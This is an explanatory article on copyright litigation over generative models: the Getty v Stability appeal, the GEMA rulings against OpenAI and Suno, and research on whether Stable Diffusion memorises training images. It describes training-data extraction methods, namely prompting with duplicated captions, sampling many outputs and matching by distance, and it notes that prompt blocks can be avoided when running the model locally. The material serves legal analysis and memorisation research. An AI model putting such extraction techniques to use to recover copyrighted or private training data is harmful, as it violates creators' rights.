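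The Court of Appeal heard the case in 2026. Getty asked it to hold Stability liable for copyright infringement in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened.

If the High Court's interpretation stands, a developer can train a model abroad and offer it for download in Britain without committing secondary infringement, provided the model has never contained copies of the training works. A comment published by Pinsent Masons after the 2025 ruling called this a way around UK copyright, but added that owners could still sue in the countries where the copying took place. Getty has said it will use the High Court's findings of fact in its American suit against Stability.

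## Can the weights hold training images? Calculation, experiments and the Munich rulings

At the London trial, Stability's expert Thomas Brox estimated that the pictures in LAION-5B take up about 220 terabytes once downloaded. That is roughly 64,000 times the size of the weights file for v1.1 to v1.4, which takes up 3.44 gigabytes. The High Court of Justice accepted his conclusion that the weights cannot store all the training images.

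### What the file size rules out

Brox's ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because the developers trained Stable Diffusion on subsets of LAION-5B. They began v1.x with LAION-2B-en, the English-language part, and went on to smaller selections of large or attractive pictures. Dividing the file by the number of pictures in a subset gives the space available for each one:

| Training subset | Pictures | Bytes of weights per picture |
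|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.32 billion | 1.5 |
| LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+ | 600 million | 5.7 |
| LAION-high-resolution | 170 million | 20 |

One picture's latent has 16,384 values. At two bytes each, they need 32,768 bytes, about 1,600 times what even the last row allows. The first row allows 1.5 bytes, or 12 bits, which is enough to tell apart only about 4,000 pictures. Emad Mostaque's podcast remark that the file can recreate any of the training pictures therefore cannot be true.

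But these figures are averages, and a network may retain more of some pictures than of others. A hundred latents would take up about 3.3 megabytes, or 0.1% of the file. The calculation shows that the model cannot hold a copy of every training picture, but it does not rule out a copy of one particular cartoon.

Early on, Rombach and Esser wrote in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that they had taken no additional steps to remove duplicates from the dataset and that they saw "some degree of memorization" of duplicated images.

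The card's training figures help explain why duplicates matter. The last stage of training for v1.4 ran for 225,000 steps on LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+, with 2,048 pictures per step. The program therefore processed about 460 million pictures, fewer than the subset contains. On average, a picture with one copy in the subset was used less than once in that stage, while a picture with 200 copies was used about 150 times.

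### Recovering whole pictures

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), the study that DeviantArt cited in *Andersen*, Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Milad Nasr and colleagues looked for training pictures that v1.4 could reproduce almost exactly. Rombach and his latent diffusion co-author Andreas Blattmann commented on early drafts. The team first used CLIP to find near-duplicates among 160 million training pictures and chose the 350,000 with the most duplicates. They then prompted the model with each picture's caption and generated 500 images per caption, 175 million in all.

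Since different starting noise normally gives a different image, the researchers looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 images were nearly identical to one another, a sign that the model kept returning to one memorised picture. They then measured how far such an image was from the training picture:

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are corresponding colour values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. The researchers counted a distance of 0.15 or less as a match. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

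They found 94 matches, and checking the 1,000 most suspicious images by eye raised the total to 109 near-copies. That is about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried, which they had chosen as the most likely to be recovered. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The team also tried the 10,000 pictures that least resembled the rest of the dataset, and recovered none.

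The rate depends heavily on the model. Using the same method on Imagen, a larger Google model trained for longer on less data, the researchers recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. About 35% of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion came with an explicit copyright notice that restricted reuse.

### Recovering parts of pictures

An output can also copy one part of a picture and change the rest. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for objects or backgrounds in the output of v1.4 that also appear, with at most minor variations, in a training picture. They took 9,000 random captions from a subset of 12 million training pictures and generated an image from each. They then used a network built to detect copies to score how closely each image resembled its nearest match in the subset.

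About 170 images, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group. None of the 9,000 images matched the picture whose caption had served as its prompt. The model had drawn on other pictures, sometimes because the prompt contained a stock phrase. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the images showed the same sofa from the training data. Duplicates mattered here too, since the closely matched training pictures had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a random picture.

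This rate is about sixty times higher than the one Nasr's team found, but the two measure different things. Nasr's team counted how many chosen pictures they could recover whole, while Somepalli's team counted how many outputs shared something with any picture in the subset. The 1.88% is probably too low for v1.4 as a whole, because the researchers searched less than 0.6% of the training data. But captions from the training data may trigger more copying than the prompts people normally write.

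Somepalli and colleagues also tested an earlier latent diffusion model, which Rombach's group had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They generated 1,000 images in each of 100 categories and saw no significant copying, so latent diffusion does not inevitably produce copies. They suspected that v1.4 copied because of its text prompts, the uneven duplication of its training images and its long training.

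Both studies are now several years old and concern a version that CompVis released. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from v2.0 and Midjourney v4 with far less computation. Webster also found "template verbatims", outputs that reproduce a training picture largely intact. Newer systems still produced these when their developers had removed duplicates. Getty's remaining copyright claim covered v2.0, so Getty could have searched that version for its own pictures. Webster's results do not show whether Getty would have found any.

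### What causes memorisation, and whether developers can remove it

Recent research has concentrated on how a prompt brings out a memorised picture. Image generators usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and the program combines the two estimates:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

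The sample code on the v1.1 model card sets $w$ to 7.5, which magnifies the prompt's effect. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) derives an equation for how this magnification affects the picture that the network predicts without the prompt at the next step. The prompt's influence can therefore carry over between steps. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces memorisation to the vectors that the text encoder produces from the prompt.

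*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that recovers memorised pictures from a single Stable Diffusion checkpoint without captions or access to the training data. The findings above could suggest that the prompt supplies part of the memorised picture, but this result is evidence against that reading.

Researchers disagree about where in the network a memorised picture is stored. *Finding NeMo* attributes memorisation to particular neurons, while *Finding Dori* argues that it is not local. This matters to any court that might order a developer to delete a work. The developer can disable a few neurons if they hold the picture, but if many weights share it, changing some of them may block one way of reproducing the picture but leave others.

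Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it. Nasr and colleagues recovered 1,280 training pictures from small models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. They recovered 986 from a model trained after they had removed 5,275 near-duplicates. They expected a larger effect for Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more strongly on duplicates. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes strengthening the influence of the text instead. Blocking prompts, as Stability did with those behind Getty's examples, hides memorisation without changing the weights, and people who run the model on their own computers can avoid the block.

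None of these experiments establishes whether Stable Diffusion memorised a particular plaintiff's picture. In one example from the study by Somepalli and colleagues, the prompt was the caption of a photograph from the 2015 Vanity Fair Oscar party, credited to a photographer for Getty Images. The output reused the background of a different photograph, from the 2017 party, whose caption does not mention Getty.

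A failed search is also weak evidence that a picture is absent from the weights, since another prompt or method might extract it. To prove memorisation, claimants have to test their own works on the version of the model they are suing over. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, did this in two cases in Munich.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I — 11 November 2025* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's language models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. The Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA a week after the London judgment.

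The judges compared the original lyrics with the chatbot's answers. They ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex, as PwC's *LG München* explains. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), such a comparison can prove memorisation if the prompt is simple. This condition matters because a user who pastes in half a song has supplied much of the text that comes back.

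The court then held that a memorised text is a reproduction under section 16 of the German Copyright Act, because the model fixes the text in physical form and people can perceive it indirectly by prompting the chatbot. The law firm CMS reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many parameters. The EU directive behind the German law covers reproduction by any means and in any form.

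OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying works to analyse text and data. The court accepted that this exception covered assembling the training data but not training the model itself (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). By August 2026 the ruling was under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

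### GEMA v. Suno

On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. CMS reports that Suno argued its model contained only mathematical patterns derived from the training data. The court disagreed because relatively simple prompts could make the model reproduce the songs.

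The judges compared Suno's model to an MP3 or JPEG file and heard about academic research on recovering training data, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). They also applied American law to training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works in the model as parameters or other data structures, and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno could still appeal in early September 2026.

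### Whether a retrievable picture is a stored copy

The comparison with JPEG answers one common argument against storage. A JPEG file describes patterns of light and colour in small blocks instead of listing each pixel's colour. It leaves out some fine detail, and a program rebuilds an approximate picture from it, but people still regard the file as a copy. The London experts' agreement that the weights do not directly store pixel values therefore does not show that the weights contain no copies.

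The comparison is imperfect because a JPEG file encodes one picture, while the weights that reproduce a training image also produce countless other pictures. Pinsent Masons says some copyright experts think a model holds only scattered information and assembles an output when prompted. On that view, no work takes a sufficiently fixed form inside the model.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much of the output comes from the prompt. When Nasr and colleagues prompted v1.4 with only the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, it returned a nearly identical version of a portrait from its training data, at a distance of 0.031. A fifteen-character name cannot supply the details of a photograph, and neither can random noise if many different starting points lead to the same picture. The details must then come from the weights, even if no single part of the file corresponds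 to the portrait.

Jakub Wyczik objects on legal grounds instead, arguing in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that treating accidental memorisation as reproduction stretches the meaning of the word and undermines the EU exception for text and data mining. This is a serious practical concern, since developers cannot know in advance exactly which works a model will memorise. But his argument is about which copies the law should permit, and does not show that the model contains none.

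### How far Munich and London conflict

The courts in Munich and London had different evidence. GEMA showed in Munich that the models could reproduce its members' works, while Getty had conceded in London that the weights contained no copies. The Freelance therefore went too far when it wrote that the Suno ruling directly contradicted the London one.

The legal questions also differed. The Munich court asked whether the model reproduced a work under German and EU law, while the London court asked whether an imported model was an "infringing copy" under a British statute. Both rulings can be right, because the London ruling does not exclude the possibility that some models contain copies.

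The two courts differ in how they describe learning. The London judge, following Brox, treated learning patterns as an alternative to storing copies. Suno relied on much the same distinction in Munich and lost. The experiments support the Munich approach on this point, because a network can learn a pattern so specific that it amounts to one picture.

The Munich rulings are still of limited help to an owner of ordinary stock photographs. Well-known songs are promising works to test for memorization because their lyrics and recordings appear in many places online, and a court can compare lyrics word for word. Judging by the results for v1.4, a model is much less likely to memorize a photograph that appears only once in its training data.
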